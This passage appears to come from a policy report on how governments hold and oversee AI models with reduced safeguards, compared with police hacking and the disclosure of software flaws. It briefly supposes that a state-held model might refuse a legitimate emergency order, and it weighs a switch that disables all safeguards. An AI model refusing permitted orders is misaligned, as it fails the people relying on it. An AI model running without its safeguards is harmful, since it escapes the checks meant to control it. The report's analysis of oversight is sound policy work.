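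In June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a milder text in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to stop a weapon, the system would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The text bars AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, but its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in the rival bills. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

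A Pentagon directive already includes the rule on human judgment, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. In June, Trump ordered it to update this directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal. Putting the rule into law would make it harder to remove.

None of this was law by mid-October. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) noted that the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add strong limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

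The provisions that Liang describes govern what the military does with AI, but do not limit how many copies of a model it may keep, or for how long. Such a limit might fit better in an earlier law, the defence act for fiscal 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses.

### Police hacking under warrant

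In the encryption disputes, the main alternative to built-in access was to let the police break into a particular suspect's device with a judge's permission. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, and three colleagues argued for this in *Lawful Hacking* (2014). They said that software always has flaws, so the police could use existing ones instead of making companies add new ones. They also wanted the police to report the flaws they used so that companies could repair them.

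Police hacking has produced results. In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a website for images of child abuse that used Tor to hide its users' locations. The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks and used an exploit to make visitors' computers reveal their internet addresses. By May 2017 it had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, and the police had identified or rescued more than 300 children.

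The operation also showed how hard it is to supervise hacking. A single warrant from a magistrate in Virginia led to searches of more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Many judges found that she had exceeded her territorial powers, though appeals courts let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. A judge in Washington state excluded the evidence in one case because the FBI would not show the defence its exploit. Prosecutors then dropped the charges to keep the exploit secret.

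Hacking also gives the police a reason to leave software flaws unfixed, and supports a trade in exploits that can leak, as happened at Trenchant. But a warrant requires a stated purpose, a judge's approval and an expiry date, all of which a permanently available unrestricted model lacks. An agency could copy these features by seeking permission to use a hosted model with fewer safeguards for one task until a set date.

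### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

When an American agency finds a flaw in software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret to use for spying. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the government's procedure for making this choice. Under rules published in 2017, a board of officials from several agencies weighs the value of the flaw to spies against the danger to everyone who uses the software. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

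There is little public evidence on how well this works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but did not say whether it had exploited them first. The government's first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not include the number it was keeping secret. The process also has gaps. After the FBI paid for a way to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone, it said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years, under earlier versions of the process.

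AI will probably strain the procedure, because a board that meets monthly cannot debate thousands of flaws. According to Forrest, Mythos Preview found flaws in every operating system and browser that Anthropic tested. Trump's June order sets up a clearinghouse, voluntary for companies, to find and check flaws and distribute patches. The order's text in the Federal Register does not require agencies to hand over flaws they want to keep.

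A review at least once a year would be useful for stored AI models too. An agency with an unrestricted variant would have to persuade officials with other interests that it still needed the model.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Copies and holder | Time limit | Logs | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | not public | not public | not public | evaluators from other agencies |
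| AISI testing | not public | not public | transcripts; live monitoring planned | public incident report; METR review planned |
| June framework | number not public; secure storage | up to 30 days, no deletion rule in the order | who used the model | none in public |
| Project Glasswing | no extra copies; Anthropic controls access | not public | not public | not public |
| Claude Gov | number not public; government systems | not public | risk scores, seen only by the government | none by Anthropic |
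| Police hacking | exploit held by police and often its seller | set by the warrant | reported to the court | a judge, sometimes defence lawyers |
| Undisclosed software flaw | held by the agency | yearly review | secret | other agencies; reports to Congress |

Much of this information is missing for the AI arrangements. Agencies could publish how long they keep a model and when they delete it, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

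### What if the vendor fails in a crisis?

Officials object that a model controlled by a vendor may become unavailable when the government most needs it. The connection may break, or the company may go bankrupt or fall out with the government. In June, the government's own export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, because the company could not easily separate foreigners from Americans. Any defender who relied on the models lost access to them.

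A short outage matters little to a tester but could be disastrous for a commander during an operation. This is a good reason for the state to hold its own copy of a model, but that copy can keep its safety training. Claude Gov already runs without Anthropic's involvement. The state's copy might still refuse an order in an emergency, so the Pentagon would need to test it on realistic emergencies beforehand and ask the developer to correct particular refusals.

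An emergency switch that turned off every safeguard would be simpler, but anyone else who gained control of it would have an unrestricted model too. The intruder at Juniper gained that kind of control over the random-number generator.

American allies have more reason to worry, because either the vendor or the US government can cut off their access. RUSI expects such restrictions to encourage other countries to develop their own models. An ally might also ask for its own copy of an American model, which would give thieves another place to steal it from.
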